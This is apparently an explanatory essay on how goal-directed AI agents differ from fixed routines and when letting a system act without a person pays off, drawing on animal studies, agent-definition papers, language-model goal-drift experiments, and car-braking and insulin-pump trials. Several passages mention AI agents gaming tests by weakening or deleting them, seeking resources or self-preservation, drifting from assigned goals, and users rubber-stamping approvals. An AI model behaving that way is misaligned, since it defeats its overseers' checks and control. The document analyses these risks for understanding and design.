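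In a much more careful test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps to as many as 15 different places. Twelve wasps repeated the inspection every time, ten broke out of the loop, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. The repetition may be useful. Some digger wasps turn round inside the burrow before pulling the prey in, so they can't skip the visit, and Brockmann thought prey pulled in backwards could easily get stuck.

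The story therefore fits only some wasps, but it still illustrates what a pure routine would look like. Keijzer's history also shows that a routine is hard to recognise by watching it, because a persistent agent will also repeat an action that sometimes fails. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change something that matters to the goal and see whether the behaviour changes too.

### How to tell a goal from a routine

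Psychologists use the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson first reported in 1981, to tell whether an animal is pursuing a goal or acting from habit. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then made the pellets unpleasant by injecting the rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate them. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer delivered anything. A rat acting from habit should press as much as before, while a rat that had been pressing to get pellets should press less, as these rats did.

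The experimenters withheld the pellets during the final test to rule out learning by trial and error. If each press had produced a pellet that now disgusted the rat, the rat could have learned to stop without ever predicting what the lever would do.

Two trained rats can press the same lever in the same way, one in pursuit of a goal and the other out of habit. The difference depends partly on how they earn their food. When the number of presses determines how much food a rat gets, its behaviour tends to stay sensitive to the value of the food. Habits form more readily when a press produces food only after an unpredictable interval, so that pressing faster barely helps.

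The same test applies to software. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a flight to a conference, and the organisers then email the user to say that they have cancelled it. A fixed booking workflow will still buy the ticket because each of its steps still works, but a goal-directed assistant that reads the email will not, because the ticket no longer serves any purpose.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) formally defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

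The main example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a strip of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it intended with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it tries to go left, the chance is 30%.

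An experimenter can change either number. If q falls to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse should go left. If instead p falls to 0.25, the mouse usually slips, so it should go left to end up on the right. If both change, going right is best again. A mouse that follows the rule "go right" fails when only one number changes. A mouse that follows the rule "go towards the cheese" copes with a change in q but fails when p changes. Only a mouse that considers both what its action does and what the result is worth gets all four cases right. It also has to learn about each change, for example over repeated trials.

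### Does the designer count?

Under the definition, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

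They say much the same about systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The finished policy generally does not, because it is frozen and would not adapt if its actions began to have different effects.

A language-model agent's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed while it works, like those of a frozen policy. But the agent can still learn about a change from its context. Suppose an administrator swaps two tools, so that "archive" now deletes files and "delete" archives them. A fixed workflow that calls "archive" every night will destroy the files. An agent that reads the administrator's notice, or sees that the files have vanished, can switch tools without retraining.

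Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions now have different consequences, and they note that ordinary language can convey this. A language model can receive the same message, so it is reasonable to say that a language-model agent passes the test whenever it responds correctly. Users will care that the thermostat cannot take in the message at all, though one could object that the language model's policy never changed either, since it always mapped a history containing the message to a different action. An agent that ignores visible evidence that an action failed, as some did in MIRAGE-Bench, does not pass.

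Whether to count the design process depends on what one wants to know. Someone with a rewired heater needs to know what the thermostat will do tonight, and knowing how the manufacturer would hypothetically react doesn't help. But leaving out retraining would be misleading for a recommendation system whose owner regularly retrains it on users' clicks. The model in use may be frozen, but if people began to respond differently to its recommendations, the next version would recommend different things.

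*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a more awkward objection, that the 2022 algorithm's result depends on how the modeller describes the system. A modeller can describe the same system with or without separate "mechanism" variables, such as the mouse's p and q. The algorithm finds an agent in one description and none in the other, and the definition doesn't settle which variables are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues accept a related point, that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the model includes. The 2024 paper adds that their algorithm is theoretical and cannot be run on a real system.

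Because of these objections, the definition can't be relied on to detect agents automatically. The question behind it is still worth asking about any particular system, because a tester can usually change an action's effect and watch how the system responds.

Other writers would not apply the test to the thermostat. The textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments* counts it as an agent with its designer's preference for a comfortable room built in, although the 1998 definition excluded it for lack of flexibility. The chapter also treats whether a system has purposes as a modelling assumption, which may suit one application and not another.

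### What does a goal save?

A delivery robot in a building with 20 doors, each of which may be open or closed on a given day, could face 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations of open and closed doors. A routine that lists a route for each combination may need up to that many branches.

A fixed routine will often need fewer rules, because many combinations share the same best route. If the conditions were independent, 20 separate rules would be enough, such as "if the parcel is heavy, take the trolley". But the usefulness of one door depends on the others, because an open door helps only if the robot can reach it and get somewhere from the other side.

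A robot with a goal needs only a search procedure and a map with 20 entries, one for each door, showing which two rooms it joins. The robot searches outwards from its current room through the open doors until it finds the destination, considering each door at most twice, once from each side. If builders add another door, the map grows by one entry, while the full list of combinations of open and closed doors doubles to 2,097,152. If a parcel must go to a different room, the routine needs a new set of routes, but the robot with the map only has to search for that room instead.

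A robot that plans its routes by searching a map also runs a fixed program, but its actions do not follow a fixed routine. The program picks each route based on where the map shows it will lead, so correcting one entry in the map changes every route that depended on it. If the robot used a stored list of routes instead, somebody would have to find and correct each affected route separately.

The saving depends on having a good model. If the map shows a door where there is a wall, the robot will plan routes through the wall. Search also takes time, which was one of the problems with the early planners. A routine avoids this delay because its steps are chosen in advance.

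### Do capable agents need a model of the world?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that one can extract this model from the agent's policy. Brooks's reactive robots suggest that an agent might get by without any model, but the proof rules this out for agents with that range.

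The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of each action's outcomes stay the same over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state, follows a policy with no randomness, and accepts both goals made of up to n sub-goals in sequence and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have the goal of either repairing a machine through a series of steps or finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

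The agent need not be perfect. Its failure rate δ (delta) means that, for every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and let P̂ be the estimate extracted from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

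The proof infers probabilities from the agent's choices. Suppose that a lever sometimes opens a gate. An experimenter gives the agent a goal that it can meet by betting either that the gate will open at most k times in n pulls or that it will open more than k times. The experimenter then raises k until the agent changes its bet, which gives an estimate of how often the lever works. An agent that chose badly between the bets would fail too often to satisfy the assumption about δ.

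An agent needs a more accurate model to achieve longer goals. For an event with P = 0.5 and an agent that succeeds 90% as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.1), the model's maximum error is about 0.24 when the goal has 11 steps (n = 11), 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (δ = 0.9) must have a model accurate to within about 0.07 if it maintains that rate on goals of 1,001 steps.

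The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. When P is 0.001, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error can be nearly five times as large as P. A capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about an unlikely accident, even though goals are supposed to have the advantage over routines in unlisted and unlikely cases.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. One cannot recover anything useful about the probabilities even from a perfect agent of this kind, because it never has to compare long courses of action.

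The theorem applies to systems that can reach many different goals over several steps, so it does not show that every system with a goal has a world model. According to the theorem, the agent's policy contains the same information as a world model, however the agent stores or uses it. This does not show that the agent consults the model the way a chess player thinks ahead.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumptions that the agent sees everything and acts without randomness. Its proof also requires a less general agent, since it uses only goals made up of two sub-goals.

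The 2025 theorem assumes that the probabilities stay fixed. A frozen policy could therefore satisfy the theorem, and so contain an excellent model of its environment, yet fail the test in Kenton and colleagues' causal definition if the environment's rules changed. A system can know how its environment works without being able to notice when the rules change.

### Looking for a goal inside a language model

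A system can fail at a task because it isn't pursuing the goal, or because it is pursuing the goal but misunderstands the situation. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes by examining both an agent's behaviour and its internal activity. The agent, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, received a complete text map of a square grid with walls and had to reach a goal square by moving one square at a time.

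The model chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. Its accuracy was 100% without obstacles and 66.6% in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which counts against the idea that the model had merely learned a habit such as "usually go right".

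Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with the useless key in 67.3% of runs.

Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that this association sometimes overrode the goal in the prompt. The distraction did little harm in the grids without a door, where the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs.

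The researchers trained probes, which are small programs, to read information from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified the contents of about 70% of squares correctly and placed the agent and the goal, on average, less than two squares from their true positions. A simpler probe scored only 39.1% on grids where the best one scored 75.7%, so the information was there but not easy to read.

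On average, 57.9% of the moves that were bad on the real grid would have been good on the map the researchers had decoded. Arghal and colleagues take this as evidence that many failures came from an inaccurate map and not from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates how many failures the map explains. With only four possible moves, a wrong move will sometimes look good on an inaccurate map by chance. The decoded maps also explained the model's moves slightly less well overall than the real grid did.

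Another probe predicted the model's next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model had reasoned about the problem and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted five moves in a row correctly 7.3% of the time before the model had reasoned, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity held some information about a plan, but not much beyond the first few moves.

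None of this proves that the model uses the map to choose its moves. Altering the internal activity at a single layer did not change the behaviour. It changed only when all the layers were altered at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The evidence from behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about the mechanism.

### When the goal drifts

An agent has to keep its goal for as long as the task lasts. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. The agents then received news articles and emails that put pressure on them to pursue the opposite goal but contained no instruction to change.

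The main score measures an agent's drift as the drop in the share of its budget that it invests in line with its goal when the pressure is applied. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when their goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt, which told them to pursue their one goal and ignore the other, significantly reduced every model's drift.

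In a harder test, the agents first pursued profit so that they could reduce emissions later, and were supposed to switch back when the fund reached a set target. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made new investments against its original goal in 240 runs, some of which began with more than 90,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds. The models were generally worse at selling the polluting shares they already held than at avoiding new ones.

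Arike and colleagues tested whether the agents drifted from an instruction only because it was far back in the text. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they instead replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

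This looks like a habit forming within a single task. An agent that has bought oil shares for 30 rounds has 30 examples of doing so in its context. But habit may not be the whole explanation. In runs that combined the switch with outside pressure, the agents were asked at the end what their goal was. GPT-4o mini named one resembling the competing goal in most runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

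All four models date from 2024, so the figures are not reliable estimates for current agents. The study advises against using the same test to compare newer models because it is too easy. Drift was worst when the agent had to stop what it had been doing, which is when a goal is supposed to be more useful than a routine. That finding is more likely to last than the figures.

### The case for routines

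Many tasks do not need this flexibility. For example, Agentless, a well-known 2024 system for repairing software bugs, used a language model in a fixed sequence of stages that located the fault, wrote possible repairs and tested them. The model did the work within each stage but did not decide what to do next. On a standard collection of bugs, Agentless did better than the open-source agents of the time, and it was cheap to run.

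That result reflected the models available in 2024, which often lost track of the task when they had to choose their own steps. Models have since become much better at long tasks, and coding agents that decide for themselves what to read, edit and test are now common. Agentless is still a good reason to use an agent only when it outperforms a good workflow.

Joy (2026), in *Alpha*, compared a scripted planner with the language model Llama-3 in a task where a simulated robot arm had to pick up a block and place it in a target area. Both faced the same faults, such as a slipping gripper or targets shifted out of reach. The planner succeeded in 48 of 75 episodes (64%) and Llama-3 in 33 of 75 (44%).

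The scripted planner outperformed the language model only in the 15 episodes where Joy corrupted the planner's output. It succeeded in all 15, and the language model in none. The language model wrote its plan as text, and when the corruption broke the required format, the software rejected the plan and the robot did not move. The scripted planner passed on its plan without converting it to text, so the corruption never reached it. These episodes therefore don't show that routines withstand corruption better. In the other 60 episodes, both planners succeeded in the same 33 and failed in the rest.

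Even so, the script was the better choice for this job. It matched the model's success rate and took 0.15 seconds per episode instead of 15.8, though it had the advantage of reading the block's true position from the simulator.

The experiment provides little evidence about the value of pursuing goals, however, because the language model made one plan at the start and did not revise it, like the planner that never looks. When the gripper dropped the block, neither system picked it up again. An agent that noticed the dropped block and tried again might have done better in those episodes, but the experiment did not include one. It also used only one model, one simple task and five episodes for each level of each fault, which is too little to generalise much from.

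Whether a fixed routine does better than an agent depends partly on how many cases the routine covers. Suppose a routine correctly handles 99% of the cases it covers and fails in all the others, while an agent correctly handles 90% of all cases. The routine does better only if it covers at least 91% of cases (0.90/0.99). If it covers 95%, it succeeds about 94% of the time. If new kinds of cases appear and its coverage falls to 85%, its success rate drops to about 84% and the agent becomes the better choice.

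A fixed routine and an agent can also work together. If the routine handles the 95% of cases it covers with 99% success, and the agent handles the rest with 90% success, the combined success rate is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 98.6%. This assumes that the software can identify which cases the routine covers and that the agent is as good at unusual cases as at ordinary ones, neither of which is guaranteed. The arrangement suits work such as processing invoices, where most documents look alike.

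Fixed routines and agents also make different kinds of errors. A well-built routine can stop when it meets a case it does not recognise, and an engineer can read its rules beforehand to see what it might do. An agent in the same situation will try something. This is useful when the alternative is waking someone at night to restart a server, but risky when a mistake could send money to the wrong account.

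### Pursuing the wrong goal

An agent pursues a badly specified goal as flexibly as a good one. If someone sets an ordinary thermostat to 30 degrees by mistake, opening a window will help cool the room. A system that pursued 30 degrees as a goal might close the window or switch on a second heater, and the better its model of the house, the more ways it would find to keep the room too hot.

A goal can also be wrong because it allows unwanted shortcuts. A coding agent with the goal of making the tests pass can repair the program, but it can also weaken or delete the tests. A routine that only reformats the code cannot do either. Forbidding one shortcut may not be enough, because a system that looks for another way when its first attempt fails will also do so when a rule blocks it. Kenton and colleagues give such risks as one motive for their work, warning that goal-directed behaviour can go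 badly wrong in circumstances the designers did not anticipate, and that agents may seek resources or try to preserve themselves because doing so helps with many goals.

Making an agent hold its goal more firmly does not solve this problem. The prompt that reduced drift in Arike and colleagues' profit-seeking agents told them to ignore emissions completely. The agents failed if they gave in to pressure, which included emails from employees and investors who thought the fund was heading in the wrong direction. If a real fund had a badly chosen goal, such emails might be the first sign that someone had noticed the mistake.

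## Why does it matter that an agent can act without human intervention?

An AI system's observations and goals affect its environment only when someone or something acts on them. An agent that acts for itself can respond sooner and handle more decisions than a person has time for, and it doesn't depend on a person noticing and following its advice. It can also learn by trying things and observing the results. However, its mistakes take effect before anyone has checked them.

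### Means and authority

An agent can act without human intervention only if it has the means, such as a connection to the brakes or a command that deletes files, and the authority to use them without a person approving each step.

MYCIN had neither the means to act nor the authority to act without human approval. Other systems can have the means without the authority. Some coding agents, for example, can run commands, but they display each one and wait for the user to press a key before running it.

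A coding agent that waits for approval still saves its user from typing commands and copying back the results. But if the user goes to lunch, the work stops at the next approval request.

Authority can also vary from one action to another. The same agent may be free to read any file but have to ask before deleting one. Engineers have drawn up scales of automation with several levels of authority, including one at which the system acts unless somebody objects in time.

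Approval gives a person control only if they have the time and information to refuse. A user who has pressed "yes" to ninety commands in a row will probably approve the next one without reading it. By then the agent has most of the authority, even if its settings require approval for every command.

### Speed

If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, a car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 km/h) covers 30 metres before the driver touches the brake. A system that reacts in 0.3 seconds starts braking after 6 metres.

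Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second when a stationary truck comes into view 40 metres ahead, and the brakes slow the car by 8 metres a second every second. Once the brakes are on, the car needs 20²/(2 × 8), or 25 metres, to stop. With the automatic system, the car travels 6 metres before braking starts, so it stops after 31 metres, 9 metres short of the truck. With the driver, it travels 30 metres before braking starts. That leaves only 10 metres for braking, so the car hits the truck at √(20² − 2 × 8 × 10), or about 15.5 metres a second, with 60% of its original kinetic energy.

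A warning can shorten the time a distracted driver takes to notice the truck, but the driver still has to understand the warning and move a foot to the brake pedal. If the truck had been visible from 60 metres away, an alert driver would have stopped after 55 metres without help. Acting without a person therefore helps most when there is very little time.

### Volume

Some decisions can wait but are too numerous for one person to check. Reviewing 200 decisions a day at two minutes each takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a working day. If the system produces 400 a day, its owner needs a second reviewer.

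The reviewer could spend ten seconds on each decision and finish all 200 in about 33 minutes, but would have time to find only obvious errors. Or the system could refer only the most doubtful 5% to the reviewer, which would take 20 minutes a day. The system would then make the other 190 decisions without review, and the reviewer would be relying on it to refer the right ten.

Medical devices can produce a similar workload for one patient. A controller that revises a dose every ten minutes makes 144 decisions a day, including 48 during eight hours of sleep, so no patient could approve them all.

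### Advice that people miss or ignore

An advisor helps only if someone notices its advice, accepts it and acts on it in time. If a driver notices 90% of warnings, responds to 80% of those, and responds soon enough in 70% of those cases, only about 50% of the warnings help (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7).

Lane-departure warnings seem to have this problem. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car makers and the US government share data, matched equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports. According to PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), cars that only warned the driver ran off the road 2% less often than cars with no lane system. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.5% to 4.7%, so the warning may have had no effect. Cars that could also steer back into the lane had 5% fewer such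 crashes, with an interval from 3.1% to 7.4%.

The intervals overlap, so these figures alone are weak evidence that steering helps more than warning. *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Model Year 2013-2020* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2022) found a larger gap, with reductions of 8% for the warning alone and 17% with steering. The paper also suggests that steering assistance may do better partly because drivers leave it switched on. Some drivers find lane warnings annoying, and there is evidence that relatively few use them, but steering assistance makes the warnings much less frequent.

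People are sometimes right to ignore advice, as when a driver ignores a collision warning because the car in front is plainly about to turn off the road. Ignoring advice does harm only when the advice was better than the person's own judgement.

### Learning by trying

Acting also lets a system learn what causes what, which it often can't do by observation alone. Suppose a program monitors a server and has records of 100 nights. The server failed on 10 of the 20 nights when engineers restarted it, and on 8 of the other 80. A program that used only these figures might estimate that restarting raises the chance of failure from 10% to 50%.

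The engineers restarted the server whenever its memory was running low. Without a restart, the server would have failed on 16 of those 20 nights. Restarting every night would have led to 18 failures in 100 nights (assuming that a restart makes no difference when there is plenty of memory), and never restarting to 24. Restarting therefore helps, although the records seem to show the opposite.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this difference. P(failure | restart) is the 50% failure rate on nights when the engineers chose to restart the server. P(failure | do(restart)) is what the rate would be if somebody restarted it every night regardless, which is 18%.

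Statisticians can often correct for a hidden cause once they have measured it, but they can't here because the engineers restarted the server every time memory was low. The records therefore contain no low-memory night without a restart, and more records of the same kind would not help. An agent that could restart the server itself could choose at random whether to do so on each low-memory night. It would soon observe failure rates of about 50% with a restart and 80% without one.

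An advisor can learn from an experiment only if somebody agrees to run it and reports the results. An agent can routinely try things itself. The chip-design agent that Liu and colleagues tested used trial runs to learn about commands when it had no documentation. But experiments that are harmless on a test server may be unacceptable on a patient.

### Collision warning and automatic braking

Researchers have begun to compare language models that advise with ones that act, but there is a much longer record of this comparison for car safety systems. A forward-collision warning alerts the driver with a light, a sound or a vibrating seat when a crash seems imminent. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes, usually after a warning. Both use sensors to watch the vehicle ahead, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of letting the system act without the driver.

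Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, compared cars that had these systems with the same models without them. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) used police reports from 22 states and counted crashes per insured vehicle. *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking* (Cicchino, 2018) applied the same method to GM cars. Aukema, Berman and colleagues made another comparison in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, using PARTS data on 93 models and 2.4 million vehicles involved in crashes.

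The table shows how much less often equipped cars ran into the vehicle ahead than cars with neither system.

| Study | Warning alone | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| Cicchino, several makes | 27% | 50% |
| Cicchino, GM | 17% | 43% |
| Leslie and colleagues, GM | 20% | 40% with a camera, 45% with radar |
| Aukema and colleagues, several makes | 16% | 49% |

In every study, these crashes fell at least roughly twice as much in cars that could brake for themselves as in cars that only warned the driver. The 2017 study also included a system that braked without warning first and worked only up to 19 miles an hour, and it reduced these crashes by 43%. Automatic braking with no warning therefore seems to have worked better than a warning alone, although the two systems were mostly on different cars.

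None of these studies assigned the equipment at random, so they have the same weakness as the server records. Both systems were optional in the GM cars from 2013 to 2015, and buyers who paid for automatic braking may have been more careful drivers. Cicchino adjusted for age, sex, marital status, insurance risk and where the owner kept the car, but insurance records don't show how closely someone follows the car in front.

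The equipment differed too, so some of the apparent benefit of braking came from better sensing. The GM cars with automatic braking used radar, in some cases together with a camera, and could detect a vehicle about 110 metres away. The cars that only warned had a camera with a range of 60 metres. A car approaching a stationary vehicle at 20 metres a second would cover those distances in 5.5 seconds and 3 seconds. The warning also worked only above 25 miles an hour, while the braking worked even at very low speeds.

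The comparison by Leslie and colleagues helps separate the two because it includes a braking system that uses only a camera. The reduction was 20% with the warning, 40% with camera-based braking, and 45% when radar was added. If the cameras were about equally good, most of the difference came from the system's ability to brake on its own. GM paid for the study and employed three of its five authors, but Cicchino's results for GM cars are similar.

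The PARTS and GM-funded studies did not know how far each car had travelled, so they measured exposure to traffic indirectly. They counted how often the cars ran into somebody, S, and how often somebody ran into them from behind, K. The second number should depend on how much a car is on the road and not on its own collision system. With e for equipped cars and u for unequipped ones, and before adjusting for other factors, the estimated reduction is

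1 − (Sₑ/Kₑ) / (Sᵤ/Kᵤ)

If equipped cars hit another vehicle 50 times for every 100 times they are hit by one, and unequipped cars hit and are hit equally often, the reduction is 50%.

This works only if automatic braking doesn't affect how often other drivers hit the car from behind, and it may well do so. In the 2017 study, Cicchino found that cars with a warning and full-speed braking were hit from behind 20% more often, and cars with only a warning 13% less often. If the same were true of the cars in the PARTS data, the reduction would be about 39% with braking (1 − 0.51 × 1.2) and about 27% with a warning alone (1 − 0.84 × 0.87). The gap would shrink from 33 percentage points to 12.

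That correction is rough because it assumes that figures from older cars apply to newer ones. The studies that counted crashes per insured vehicle don't rely on that assumption, and they found gaps of 23 and 26 points. It seems safe to conclude that braking prevents more of these crashes than warning does, but not to say exactly how many more.

Newer data can't settle the question, because few recent cars have only the warning. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) dropped the comparison for this reason. It found that automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes by 46% in cars from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in cars from 2021 to 2023. The University of Michigan's transport research institute (UMTRI, 2026) reports a 57% reduction in rear-end crashes with injuries for GM cars from 2020 to 2024. These figures compare cars that have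 automatic braking with cars that have no system, so they include whatever the warning contributes.

### Insulin pumps

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too much can make it dangerously low within hours. In sensor-augmented pump therapy, the user checks their glucose level on a sensor and directs a pump to deliver insulin. A closed-loop system adds an algorithm that reads the sensor and adjusts the pump by itself.

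Diabetes researchers call the sensor-augmented pump "open loop", although a user who sees a high reading and gives more insulin is responding to feedback. The pump can deliver insulin in both open-loop and closed-loop systems, but the algorithm is allowed to adjust the dose itself only in a closed-loop system.

Here researchers can assign treatments at random, so people's choice of equipment doesn't bias the comparison. In a six-month trial that Brown and colleagues published in 2019, 112 people used a closed loop and 56 used a sensor-augmented pump. The share of time that glucose stayed within the target range of 3.9 to 10.0 millimoles per litre rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

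A smaller trial found almost the same difference but isolated the effect of authority less well. *Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* describes 29 adults assigned to use a closed loop and their usual pump in turn. Their glucose was in range 76.2% of the time with the closed loop and 65.6% with the usual pump. Only 11 of the 29 used a glucose sensor in their usual care, so the closed loop gave most of them better sensing as well as automatic dosing, and the trial can't show how much each contributed.

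*Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of closed-loop insulin delivery*, the protocol for a trial with very young children, has the cleanest design. Each child used a pump and sensor for two 16-week periods, one with the closed loop and one without. Without it, the software did not even suspend insulin automatically when glucose was low. Parents received training before both periods. Results published in 2022 showed that the share of time the children's glucose was in range was 8.7 percentage points higher with the closed loop.

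Even these trials are limited, because patients and parents know which treatment they are using, and that may change how closely they watch the readings. The closed loop can also include more than one automatic function. The system in a trial protocol by Bally, Thabit and colleagues (2017), *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, combined automatic dosing with a feature that suspends the pump. Such a trial can still test the value of letting a system act without the user, since both functions do so, but it can't show how much of the benefit came from the dosing algorithm.

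The evidence in pregnancy is less consistent. A review, *Clinical Effectiveness of Different Technologies for Diabetes in Pregnancy*, found two crossover trials with 32 women in total. One found significantly more time in range with the closed loop, while the other found 62.3% against 60.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither found a significant difference in the total amount of insulin. If closed loops do help, this suggests they help mainly by delivering insulin at better times. That fits the argument from speed and volume, but the trials are too small to show it.

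Most of these systems are "hybrid", meaning that the user still decides on the insulin for meals. *Behavioral Patterns and Associations with Glucose Control* analyses a 12-week trial in which participants used a dose calculator for meals whether or not the closed loop was running. The device was an advisor at mealtimes and an agent the rest of the time. This division makes sense because insulin takes a while to work, and the user knows about a meal before eating it, while the sensor detects it only once glucose has started to rise.

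### When is intervening worth the risk?

A system with the authority to act on its own can respond to a danger that does not exist. A car, for example, can mistake something harmless, such as a shadow or a bridge, for an obstacle and brake hard on a clear road, which drivers call "phantom braking."

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, L the loss that intervening would avoid, and C the cost of intervening when there is no danger. Intervening saves L with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p. It pays when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

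p > C / (C + L)

Suppose L, the harm prevented by responding to a real danger, is 100, while a false warning does 1 unit of harm and unnecessary braking does 20. A warning is then worthwhile when the probability of danger is above about 1% (1/101), but braking is worthwhile only above about 17% (20/120). The system therefore needs much stronger evidence to brake than to warn.

The harm from false braking depends partly on how close the car behind is and how quickly it brakes. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres a second and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, that driver needs a gap of at least 30 metres to avoid a crash. If the car behind brakes automatically after 0.3 seconds, 6 metres is enough. A false alarm on an empty road may only startle the driver, but in heavy traffic it can cause a rear-end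 crash, which the system is supposed to prevent.

False braking may help explain why Cicchino found that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind more often. But that finding doesn't measure false braking, because a car that brakes hard for a real obstacle can also surprise the driver behind.

False warnings do more harm than the formula suggests if they lead people to ignore later ones. When a system warns at a probability of just over 1%, about 99 in 100 warnings at that level are false. One unnecessary beep does little harm, but a driver who hears 99 of them may ignore the system or switch it off before the real warning comes.

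The 1% threshold is also correct only if a warning avoids the whole loss, which it does not. In the PARTS comparison, warnings alone prevented about a third as many crashes as warnings with braking (16% against 49%). If a warning avoids a third of the loss, it is worth giving when the probability of danger is above about 3%. Braking instead of warning reduces the loss by another 67 when the danger is real and increases it by 19 when it is not, so braking is better above 19/(19 + 67), or about 22%. The system should do nothing below 3%, warn between 3% and 22%, and brake above 22%.

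The GM system that Cicchino studied worked in a similar order, warning the driver first and braking only if a crash was imminent and the driver had not responded. Waiting leaves less time to act, but it also provides evidence, because a driver who does nothing as the gap closes is more likely to crash and more likely not to have seen the danger.

An agent has less reason to intervene when people respond well to warnings. If a warning avoids 90% of the loss, braking is the better choice only when the probability of danger is above about 66%. If a warning avoids as much of the loss as braking does, braking is never worth its added drawbacks.

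Large trucks may be close to that case. According to IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020), researcher Eric Teoh compared trucks from 62 carriers over more than two billion miles. Warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 44%, and automatic braking reduced them by 41%. The result surprised the researchers, given what they knew about passenger cars. They suggest it may reflect who drives trucks and how, or differences between the carriers' systems. If professional drivers do respond more reliably, a warning could give them most of the benefit of automatic braking without the risk of a false stop. The institute did not draw that conclusion, and its president recommended that front crash prevention be standard on all new large trucks.

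A warning is therefore better than automatic action when a person has time to respond and is likely to, especially if a mistaken intervention would be harmful. It is also better when the person knows something important that the system can't sense, such as when an insulin pump's user is about to eat. A pump can't take back insulin it has delivered, so an unnecessary dose is much harder to correct than an unnecessary alert.

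Designers can make the same calculation for each action, without choosing between an agent and an advisor for the whole job. A coding agent can undo a bad edit in seconds, so making the user approve every edit wastes time. But it should ask before deleting a customer database, even if it is 95% sure that nobody needs it, because asking takes a minute and the user may know that there is no backup.

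## What changes when the same AI acts instead of advising?

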